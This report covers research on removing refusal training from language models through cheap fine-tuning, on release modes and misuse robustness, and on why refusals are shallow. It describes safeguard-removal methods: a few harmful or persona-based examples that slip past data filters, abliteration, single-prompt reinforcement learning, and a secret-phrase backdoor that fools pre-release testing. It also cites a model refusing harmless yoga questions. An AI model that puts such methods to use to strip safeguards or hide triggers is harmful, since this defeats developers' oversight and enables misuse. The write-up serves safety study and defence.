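# Removing safety training by fine-tuning, and how far release mode decides robustness to misuse

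## Refusal training, release modes and how alignment proposals were judged in 2020

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. It works by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Researchers have found that a small, inexpensive amount of further training removes the refusals. Misuse robustness, meaning how hard it is for someone with harmful aims to get harmful help from a model, may therefore depend more on who has access to the weights than on how the developer trained the model.

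### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, which passes information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, some of it dangerous,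 but it only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may well continue with more questions.

In instruction tuning, the developer makes the model usable by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer, adjusting the weights to make such answers more likely.

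Refusal training applies the same tools to harmful requests. The examples pair these requests with polite refusals, and the raters prefer the refusals to helpful answers. The developer adjusts the same weights the model uses to write poems and correct code, so the model learns to refuse without a separate component for refusing.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. That software can include filters, which block harmful material in a model's inputs and outputs. Developers increasingly add filters and monitors to refusal training, although attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate. The location of a safeguard matters a good deal for misuse, because filters run on the developer's servers while refusals are part of the weights. Somebody who downloads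 the weights therefore gets the refusals but can run the model without a filter.

### What fine-tuning changes, and why it became cheap

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a university on texts in a language the original developer neglected. The technique can be used for good or harmful purposes. Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and the developer's round has no mathematical priority over a later round by somebody else.

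Expense used to be the obstacle to fine-tuning large models. Retraining every weight takes enough memory to hold all the weights and the extra values the training algorithm stores for each one, and it produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, used the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as its example and called separate fully fine-tuned copies of it prohibitively expensive.

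Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. The weights of a layer form large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Instead of changing W, the method learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number, and the layer then uses

W + BA

in place of W. Suppose that d and k are both 10,000 and r is 8. W has 100 million entries; B and A together have 160,000, or 0.16% as many. Once training is over, the user can add the product BA into W for good, and the model runs exactly as fast as before.

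*LoRA* reports that its method can fine-tune GPT-3 with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory. Memory use falls by less because the frozen weights still have to fit in memory. On the four models tested, the method matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab offers an intuition for why such a small add-on is enough. Pretraining draws on tens of trillions of word fragments, and a model needs its trillion weights to store what it learns from them. The later stages of training use far smaller datasets on narrower subjects, so it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights for what a gigabit or a megabit of data can teach. The company's experiments support this, at least for well-chosen settings. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, summarises those experiments and reports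 that the add-on can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. The savings in memory and storage are larger, and they put fine-tuning within reach of people who do not own a data centre.

Fine-tuning a leading model costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build one. This benefits small firms, universities and speakers of minority languages, as well as anyone who wants a model without refusals.

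### Release modes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. It builds on *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which arranges release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels. They distinguish using a model through an API from fine-tuning it through an API, and releasing only the weights from releasing the weights, training data and code together.

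That last distinction matters for science because nobody can rebuild a model from its weights. It matters less for misuse, since someone who wants to change a model's behavior needs the weights but not the original data. This is why such a release is usually called "open-weight" rather than "open-source". Four release modes cover most cases relevant to misuse, and they differ in what the developer can still do after the release.

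| Release mode | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Answers, through an app or an API | Filter requests and answers, watch accounts, ban users, patch the model for everybody, withdraw it |
| Hosted with fine-tuning | Answers from a version trained on their own data, which stays on the developer's servers | All of the above; also screen the customer's data and test the changed version before the customer can use it |
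| Restricted to vetted users | Hosted access or, in some cases, the weights, for people whom the developer has checked | With hosted access, all of the above, and the developer knows who each user is; with the weights handed over, enforce a contract |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to download, run and change | Publish a better version, invoke the licence, ask websites to remove copies |

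Hosting a model helps the developer limit misuse because every request passes through the developer's machines. A developer that learns of a new trick for getting harmful answers can block it for all users at once, including those who want to keep using it. An account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests also leaves a record. Hosting doesn't make a model safe by itself, since the developer still has to review such records and act on them.

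A developer gives up part of this control when it offers a fine-tuning service, which trains a hosted model on a customer's own data. The customer can influence the weights without having a copy of them. The developer can inspect the data before training and refuse the job, so the protection is limited by the developer's ability to recognise harmful data.

Once a model's weights are open, the remaining tools against misuse are weak. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it, and a user with harmful aims has good reason to keep the old one. Licences may forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, judge such terms hard to enforce. They cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Takedowns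 are somewhat more effective. Bengio and colleagues expect that removing a model from sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face will stop many casual users, though not a motivated one who can find a copy elsewhere or has already stored one.

The modes also differ in whether a developer can reverse the decision. A developer can host a model for a year, study how people use it, and then publish the weights, but cannot withdraw them afterward, because others can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. Open-weight models, in the words of Özcan and colleagues, "come with no undo button". This irreversibility is the case for staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups and looks for faults at each stage, while it is still possible to stop. A developer who publishes weights also has to judge the model against everything people will later learn to do with it,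 not only the attacks already known.

A hosted model's resistance to misuse depends partly on how well its weights are protected from theft. Anyone who stole them would have everything that an open release gives, probably without the developer's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

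There are still reasons to release weights openly, despite this asymmetry. People who run a model on their own machines keep sensitive data to themselves, and outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that an API does not allow. Özcan and colleagues worry about irreversibility but argue for tiers, in which a developer opens a model once there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. That judgement matters more now that open-weight models have improved. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the leading hosted models on prominent tests.

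### Hubinger's four criteria

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI do what people want, have mostly compared plans for training models, with little attention to how the models are released. The standard example is *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020), which compares eleven such plans. Hubinger complained that earlier work had mostly examined proposals one at a time and had neglected half of the alignment problem. Several of the proposals build on amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the next model learns from the two working together. In another, "microscope AI", the model never acts, and people only study what it has learned.

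Hubinger judged each proposal on four criteria, two of them about alignment:

- **Outer alignment** concerns the objective that the developer trains for. If a model really did try to achieve that objective, would we like the model?
- **Inner alignment** concerns the result of the training. How can the procedure guarantee that the model it produces is in fact trying to achieve the objective, and has not picked up some other aim that merely looked the same during training?
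- **Training competitiveness** is a matter of cost. Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the procedure without throwing the lead away?
- **Performance competitiveness** is about the finished product: whether it would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

He included the last two because a plan to do nothing is safe but useless, and because a safe method won't be used if no leading team can afford it.

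AI safety via debate, one of the eleven proposals, shows how the criteria work. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The proposal is outer aligned if honest and helpful argument is the strategy most likely to win, which Hubinger considered very much an open question. Inner alignment would depend on the debaters, who would get tools for inspecting each other's workings and would win by exposing deception. He doubted that training them to do so would be easy. On training competitiveness, the record of self-play in games such as Go was encouraging, but using a human judge slows training down. Performance looked strong in theory because arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answers to an enormous class of problems, though he noted that no real model is arbitrarily strong.

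This scheme does not address misuse, and the full text does not mention users with harmful aims, the release or theft of weights, APIs, or fine-tuning by outsiders. A few passages come close. In discussing amplification, Hubinger notes that the people in the process might "accidentally (or purposefully)" follow a misaligned policy, but these people take part in training and are not customers of the finished model. He also worries that an AI confined to science and engineering could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. That concern is about what spreads from a model, but the danger he has in mind is still a misaligned AI, not a malicious person. When he uses the phrase "adversarial attacks", the attacker is the overseer, who probes the model for catastrophic behaviour. He uses "deploy" only to discuss whether a model goes into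 use or, where a proposal trains two models together, which of them does.

In the discussion beneath the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, one commenter graded the proposals on two further criteria, "taking-over-the-world competitiveness" and how far the commenter would trust the system in unfamiliar territory. Nobody in the thread asked who else might get hold of the system either.

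This omission is defensible, because Hubinger's subject was an AI that pursues the wrong ends of its own accord, which is a different problem from a model that helps a poisoner as asked. But open release already had a precedent in 2020. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, the model Hubinger cites as evidence that prediction works, in 2019.

The scheme implicitly assumes that the team that trains the model keeps control of it. The team inspects the model, discards it if the inspection finds something bad, and otherwise deploys it, so the model in use is always the one that passed inspection. A hosted release can keep it that way if the developer secures the weights and controls any fine-tuning. An open release cannot, because from the first day anyone who downloads the weights can make a different model from them at little cost. If a safeguard lasts only while nobody else can change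 the weights, it is unclear how much the training method itself protects against misuse.

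## Fine-tuning experiments that removed refusals from open-weight models

In October 2023, three research groups separately published experiments on whether refusals survive further training. Using similar methods, they tested a model that already refused harmful requests on a fixed set of such requests, fine-tuned it on a small amount of data, and tested it on the same requests again. They also checked whether the model could still do ordinary tasks, because a model that answers every request with nonsense would also appear to have stopped refusing.

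### Two models and three kinds of training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed of the three experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used two models with different release modes. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model for which OpenAI had recently opened a fine-tuning service.

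The researchers based their test on the two companies' lists of forbidden uses. They collected 30 harmful instructions in each of 11 categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and privacy violations, for a total of 330. They left out a few forbidden uses, such as medical diagnosis and tailored legal advice, because OpenAI's models already complied with most such requests.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 using the company's usage policy, the instruction and a scoring guide. A refusal scored 1, and an answer that carried out the instruction in full, disregarding the policy, scored 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is a fairly strict form of attack success rate because it excludes answers that contained prohibited content but did not fully carry out the instruction.

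Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on openly harmful examples, on examples that were harmful only by implication, and on ordinary datasets with no harmful purpose. The training examples for the openly harmful runs did not overlap with the test. Within each comparison a model also worked under the same standing instructions before and after training, so the change in its rate reflects the training and not the wording around it. (The starting rates below differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.)

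| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest rate reached) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
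| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 18.8% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples meant five weight updates. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe. Ten examples removed about half of Llama's refusals on this measure, and fifty removed 80%.

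The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is in some ways more surprising, because nobody outside OpenAI held the model's weights. OpenAI screened customers' data, but none of the 100 openly harmful examples set off the screening. The researchers also ran the examples through moderation tools, which flag offensive or dangerous text. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, using the experiment's grading guide, flagged all 100 examples, so a stricter filter was already possible in 2023.

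The implicitly harmful examples were meant to get past such a filter. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations by hand to train the model to adopt a persona that puts obedience first. The conversations contained no toxic or sensitive language, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. When the researchers only described the persona to the original models, the harmfulness rate stayed at zero. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate reached 87.3%.

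The researchers tried two remedies that a hosting company could apply. The first was to mix examples of refusal into the customer's data. With 100 of these added to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, but still far above the original 1.8%. The second was to test the finished model before handing it over. To see whether an attacker could defeat such a test, the researchers trained a version to refuse normally but comply when a request ended in a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

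OpenAI learned of these results before publication and may have changed its service afterwards, so the results describe the service as it was in 2023. Hosting did not protect GPT-3.5 Turbo once OpenAI accepted training data from outside users. Unlike Meta, however, OpenAI could still tighten its safeguards afterwards.

### Larger models and a wider range of developers

A model with 7 billion weights was small even in 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) tested whether the refusals of larger models hold better, using all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, up to 70 billion weights. The largest was the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The researchers used low-rank adaptation and stored the original weights at lower precision so that the whole model fitted on one GPU, the type of chip that does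 most AI computation. Their budget for renting the GPU and generating the training data was under $200.

The fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public collection. Lermen and colleagues thought AdvBench had significant limitations and built a second test of 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of them (95%) and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). A further 103 questions asked for help with copyright violations, a subject absent from the training data. With these included, the fine-tuned model still refused only 1.9%, so it had learned to answer more than the kinds of question it was trained on.

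A cleverly worded prompt can already get harmful answers out of an unaltered model, but adding fine-tuning removes more of the refusals. Lermen and colleagues tested this with a simple, well-known trick of wording, which lowered the refusal rate of the original Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%. The same trick left no refusals in the fine-tuned models with 7 and 70 billion weights. A change to the weights also lasts, whereas a person who relies on prompts has to work around the refusals with each new request.

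The largest model's general ability did not decline on two standard tests. Its score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The researchers also fine-tuned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with similar success. They did not release the altered weights, the training data or the exact method.

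*Shadow Alignment* (2023) reports experiments on eight models from five organisations, including Falcon, InternLM and Baichuan 2 as well as Llama 2, which makes it hard to attribute the loss of refusals to a peculiarity of Meta's safety training. The experiments used 100 malicious examples and one hour of GPU time, and the altered models still responded appropriately to ordinary questions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, also cite BadLlama, an experiment in which Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.

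### Experiments on newer models

These models are old, and developers have since put much more work into safety training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on two later families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with models from half a billion to 405 billion weights. Their harmful training set contained 51 requests with compliant answers. They tested the models on open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, rather than on general criminal requests. Of these questions, 283 concerned biology.

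The original Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, although Llama 3.3 70B complied noticeably more often. After safeguard removal, the rate rose as high as 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals both by fine-tuning and by abliteration, which edits the weights directly and needs no further training. Their standard software could not fine-tune the largest Llama model on one server with eight high-end GPUs, so they fine-tuned a compressed version. Even so, they removed refusals from a model almost six times the size of Llama 2-Chat 70B, using equipment that a company or a university department can rent.

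This experiment also qualifies the claim that general ability survives. Scores on multiple-choice questions barely moved, as in 2023. But when the models wrote free answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, graded by another language model, the fine-tuned versions typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals. The loss was smaller in the larger models, and abliteration caused hardly any. Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered quality by a similar amount, which suggests that the damage came from a short and crude round of training rather than from the removal of refusals. Lermen and colleagues had measured general ability only with multiple-choice tests, so they could have missed a loss of this kind.

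In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the training data to a single request. Their paper, *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), used reinforcement learning instead of written-out harmful answers. The model writes several answers to the request, a second model scores them by how fully and specifically they carry it out, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. An accompanying article (Microsoft, 2026) notes that developers normally use the same technique, with a different reward, to make models better behaved.

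The request was a comparatively mild one about disinformation. Russinovich and colleagues tried it on 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion weights from six families, including Gemma, Qwen, Ministral and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Several were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They measured the attack success rate on five sets of harmful requests and ordinary ability on six other tests.

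GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, is the clearest example because it refused very reliably before training. Its attack success rate was practically zero on four of the five collections. After training on the one request, the rate was 94% on AdvBench, 96% on HarmBench, 91% on JailbreakBench and 46% on StrongREJECT. On the fifth collection, Sorry-Bench, the rate rose from 13% to 93%. It increased in nearly all of Sorry-Bench's 44 categories, including violent crime and terrorism, which were unrelated to the training request.

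Russinovich and colleagues compared methods by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of ordinary ability that a model kept, so a method that badly damages the model's ordinary ability scores poorly. On this combined score, training on the single request averaged 79%, compared with 81% for training on a larger set of requests and 69% for abliteration. The models usually kept their ordinary ability to within a few per cent, though not on every test. The single-request version of GPT-OSS-20B improved slightly in mathematics, but its score for following detailed instructions dropped from 0.69 to 0.59.

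Although the method trains on a single prompt, it uses much more compute per example than the 2023 experiments, because the model has to produce fresh answers throughout the training and another model has to score them all. It removes the need to find or write harmful answers, which is the part a person without expertise would find hardest. The Microsoft group shares its code only on request, for legitimate research.

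### Has newer refusal training raised the cost?

These experiments don't suggest that refusals have become harder to remove. Researchers used 10 to 100 examples in 2023, 51 in 2025 and one in 2026, and the later models refused at least as reliably before fine-tuning. Much of the drop is due to better attack methods, so the numbers alone are not enough to show that newer refusals are weaker. The Microsoft experiment allows a closer comparison because it applied one method to Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The method removed refusals in each case, and its results varied less from model to model than those of older methods.

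Model size is more likely to make an attack expensive. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B took one GPU, Llama 3.1 405B took a server full of them, and the Microsoft group tested no model with more than 20 billion weights. An attack on the largest open-weight models would require more equipment and more skill in running it. A hospital adapting the same model would need these too, and the requirements tend to shrink as hardware and software improve. Refusal training does not add to these requirements, but training designed to survive tampering has to be tested separately.

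Microsoft adds that its result does not mean current safety training is ineffective, since such training meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. The results above are consistent with this, as GPT-OSS-20B refused almost every harmful request when run with the weights OpenAI published. An attack success rate near zero is good evidence of how a model responds to users who only type questions, but it did not predict how this model would respond once a user retrained it.

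### Refusal counts and automated judges

The experiments rely on many thousands of answers, too many for people to read, and the method of counting refusals affects the results. The easiest method is to search each answer for stock phrases of apology or refusal and treat any answer without them as compliance. Lermen and colleagues did this on AdvBench. On their own test, they also had a person read all 886 answers from the fine-tuned model, and they added any refusals the search had missed to the total.

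Qi and colleagues compared several ways of judging whether the same answers were harmful. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 harmful examples, the phrase search counted 90.9% of its answers as harmful, and GPT-4 gave 91.8% the top harmfulness score. Three standard moderation tools flagged only 2% to 10% of them. These tools mainly look for toxic or explicit language, which working malware doesn't contain.

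The methods disagree when a model complies only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the phrase search counted 44.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 counted 31.8%. In one example of this kind of disagreement, a model was asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. It wrote an article in the proper format but concluded that there was no good evidence for a link. The phrase search counted the answer as harmful because it contained no refusal, while GPT-4 gave it a 1. The phrase search can also make the opposite error, counting an answer as safe because it opens with an apology, even if it then supplies everything the user asked for.

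The Microsoft results show a larger discrepancy. An abliterated version of GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 98% on HarmBench and 18% on StrongREJECT. The two benchmarks contain different requests, which may explain part of the difference. But StrongREJECT is also designed to expose "empty" jailbreaks, where a model agrees to help and then offers nothing of substance, and a gap of 80 points is a good reason not to rely on one benchmark. Refusals fell on every measure, but it is much less certain how much harmful help replaced them.

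Even a careful automated judge mostly assesses whether an answer does what the user asked, and it cannot reliably tell whether the answer is correct. Lermen and colleagues print an article that their altered model wrote on request, claiming that cigarettes carry no real health risks. The article complies with the request, but it would be poor propaganda because it cites a study by a "Dr. John Smith" and concedes more than once that smoking is dangerous. Instructions for something technically difficult could have flaws that are much harder to spot, and the judge would still give the top score to a fluent, detailed answer that was wrong.

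The experiments leave little doubt that a small amount of fine-tuning removes refusals broadly and preserves most of the model's ability, because the researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, on requests it had mostly not seen in training. They provide weaker evidence about whether the answers would help a criminal. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment of harm is "somewhat conceptual" and that judging the harm's realism and magnitude would take experts from many fields. Lermen and colleagues considered the misuse risk from models of that period limited, and based their warning on more capable future models.

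According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the ideal test would pair realistic dangerous questions with correct answers from experts, but they knew of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They instead used harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. The results show that a model keeps the relevant knowledge after its safeguards are removed, but not that it can turn this knowledge into a plan that works, or that a person would get further with the model than with a search engine.

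### Loss of refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

The bottom rows of the table from Qi and colleagues cover a different problem, fine-tuning with no attacker involved. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a language model to discuss images. The researchers made one training pass through each dataset, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama. The harmfulness rate rose in all five cases, to between 12% and 19% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and to 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

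These increases are much smaller than those from the deliberate attacks, and most harmful requests still did not get a fully harmful answer. In both models and with every dataset, malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were more vulnerable than other categories, which may mean that the developers' safety data covered them less well. More aggressive training than Meta recommended generally led to more harmful answers, but longer training did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers was 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five, possibly because the model had become worse at answering all questions, including harmful ones.

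Mixing refusal examples into Alpaca helped only a little. With 500 of them, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7%, and using 1,000 brought no further improvement. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. The explanation also matters for deliberate attacks, because an attacker could search for the harmless-looking datasets that weaken refusals the most, and a filter on training data would find nothing harmful to flag.

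Ordinary developers may not notice that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and trusts the safety training it came with. The model may become better at tutoring but worse at declining dangerous questions, and a test of its tutoring would show only the improvement. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if a well-meaning developer publishes the adapted weights or offers the model to the public, people with harmful aims can use it without having to remove the refusals themselves.

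Microsoft therefore advises teams to repeat their safety tests, as well as the usual capability tests, whenever they adapt a model. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can make safety testing compulsory before a customer gets access. The secret-phrase experiment is less of a worry when the customer is not trying to deceive anyone. A developer that releases open weights can ask for the same test in the licence, but each downstream developer decides whether to run it.

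## Why so little training is enough

Several research groups have looked inside models to find out why as few as ten examples can undo so much refusal training. Their explanations depend on the difference between what a model knows and whether it answers.

### Knowledge and willingness

A model learns about chemistry, programming or fraud during pretraining. Refusal training comes later and changes how likely the model is to use that knowledge in a reply, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Ten fine-tuning examples could not teach a model chemistry, but they only have to change whether it answers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that attackers' fine-tuning often removes refusals rather than adding harmful capabilities.

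The same thing happens in image generators. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1 on pictures of Pokémon. Before fine-tuning, only 3% of its images contained an artist's signature, even when the prompt called for one. Afterwards, 25% did. The Pokémon pictures contained no signatures, so the model must already have been able to draw them.

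### What ordinary fine-tuning optimises

Let D be the fine-tuning data, a set of requests x with desired replies y. Each reply is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, and θ stands for the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = average over D of [ −log P(y₁ | x; θ) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) − … ]

Each term is a penalty for one token, which is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. At every step, the training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the total penalty (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

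This formula has no term for the model's earlier behavior, and the original weights are only the starting point for training. If D contains no harmful requests paired with refusals, a model that has lost its refusals can score just as well as one that has kept them. A careful developer can add refusal examples or a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but an attacker has no reason to do either.

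This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula doesn't protect grammar or arithmetic either, and both mostly survive. A short round of training leaves the weights close to where they started, so most abilities remain. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes the loss of refusals as selective for this reason, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting does not adequately explain it. Something about how models learn to refuse must make refusals unusually easy to lose.

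### The first words of a reply

One candidate comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a paper with the same lead author as the 2023 experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model of similar size, with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. The researchers took the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, attached a ready-made harmful answer to each, and went through the answers token by token. At each position they measured how far the chat model's predictions for the next token differed from the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

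KL = sum over all tokens w of P_chat(w) × log [ P_chat(w) / P_base(w) ]

which is zero where the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Refusals also tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by inserting them at the start of replies from the base models, which had no refusal training. Without an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective of five refusal openings, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from pretraining that text beginning with an apology seldom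 goes on to give instructions.

Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing very little. The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. The usual training methods provide no incentive to lower the second factor as well. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the start, so the examples don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once these all begin with a refusal, training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

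Qi and colleagues then tracked an attack as they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The penalties and gradients were by far the largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model would normally apologize but the examples contained an answer. Training changed the model's predictions most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

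The same mechanism might explain why harmless data weakens refusals. Chat models learn to start ordinary replies with a stock phrase of agreement, while many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch again produces large gradients at the first tokens, and the resulting changes may also weaken refusals. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but it is consistent with how early the damage appeared. When they trained the model to write database queries, the attack success rate reached 13.6% within ten updates and was only 14.9% after more than 600.

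A more direct test was to protect the first tokens during fine-tuning, which should prevent the damage if it occurs there. A modified fine-tuning formula strongly discouraged departures from the original model over the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged them afterwards. With this formula, the 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 4.6% instead of 88.9%. With weak protection at every position, the rate was 86.2%. Part of the benefit came from taking smaller steps at the start of training. Without them the rate was 29.1%, but smaller steps alone did not help. These results are good evidence that the damage occurs at the first tokens, at least in the two models tested. The method can defend against attackers only where the developer controls the fine-tuning.

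### The refusal direction

Other researchers have studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, these change with every input. Each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have often found directions in this space that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as truth or sentiment.

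In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They examined 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Intervening both ways shows that the direction affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

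Erasing the direction barely affected the models' knowledge. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the MMLU exam and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores dropped consistently across models only on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The team estimated that the computing for a model of this size cost under $5. Abliteration, one of the safeguard-removal methods used in the later experiments, grew out of this finding.

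Fine-tuning may remove refusals in the same way, and *RefusalGuard* provides some evidence that it does. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the directions associated with refusal less and less, and the attack success rate rose. The two changes occurred together, but the measurements don't show that one caused the other.

Later work has found that more than a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones, which are continuous ranges of directions that all control refusal, as well as directions that work independently of each other. Their directions also caused about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores than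 those found by comparing averages, so some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw on that test probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from removing refusals.

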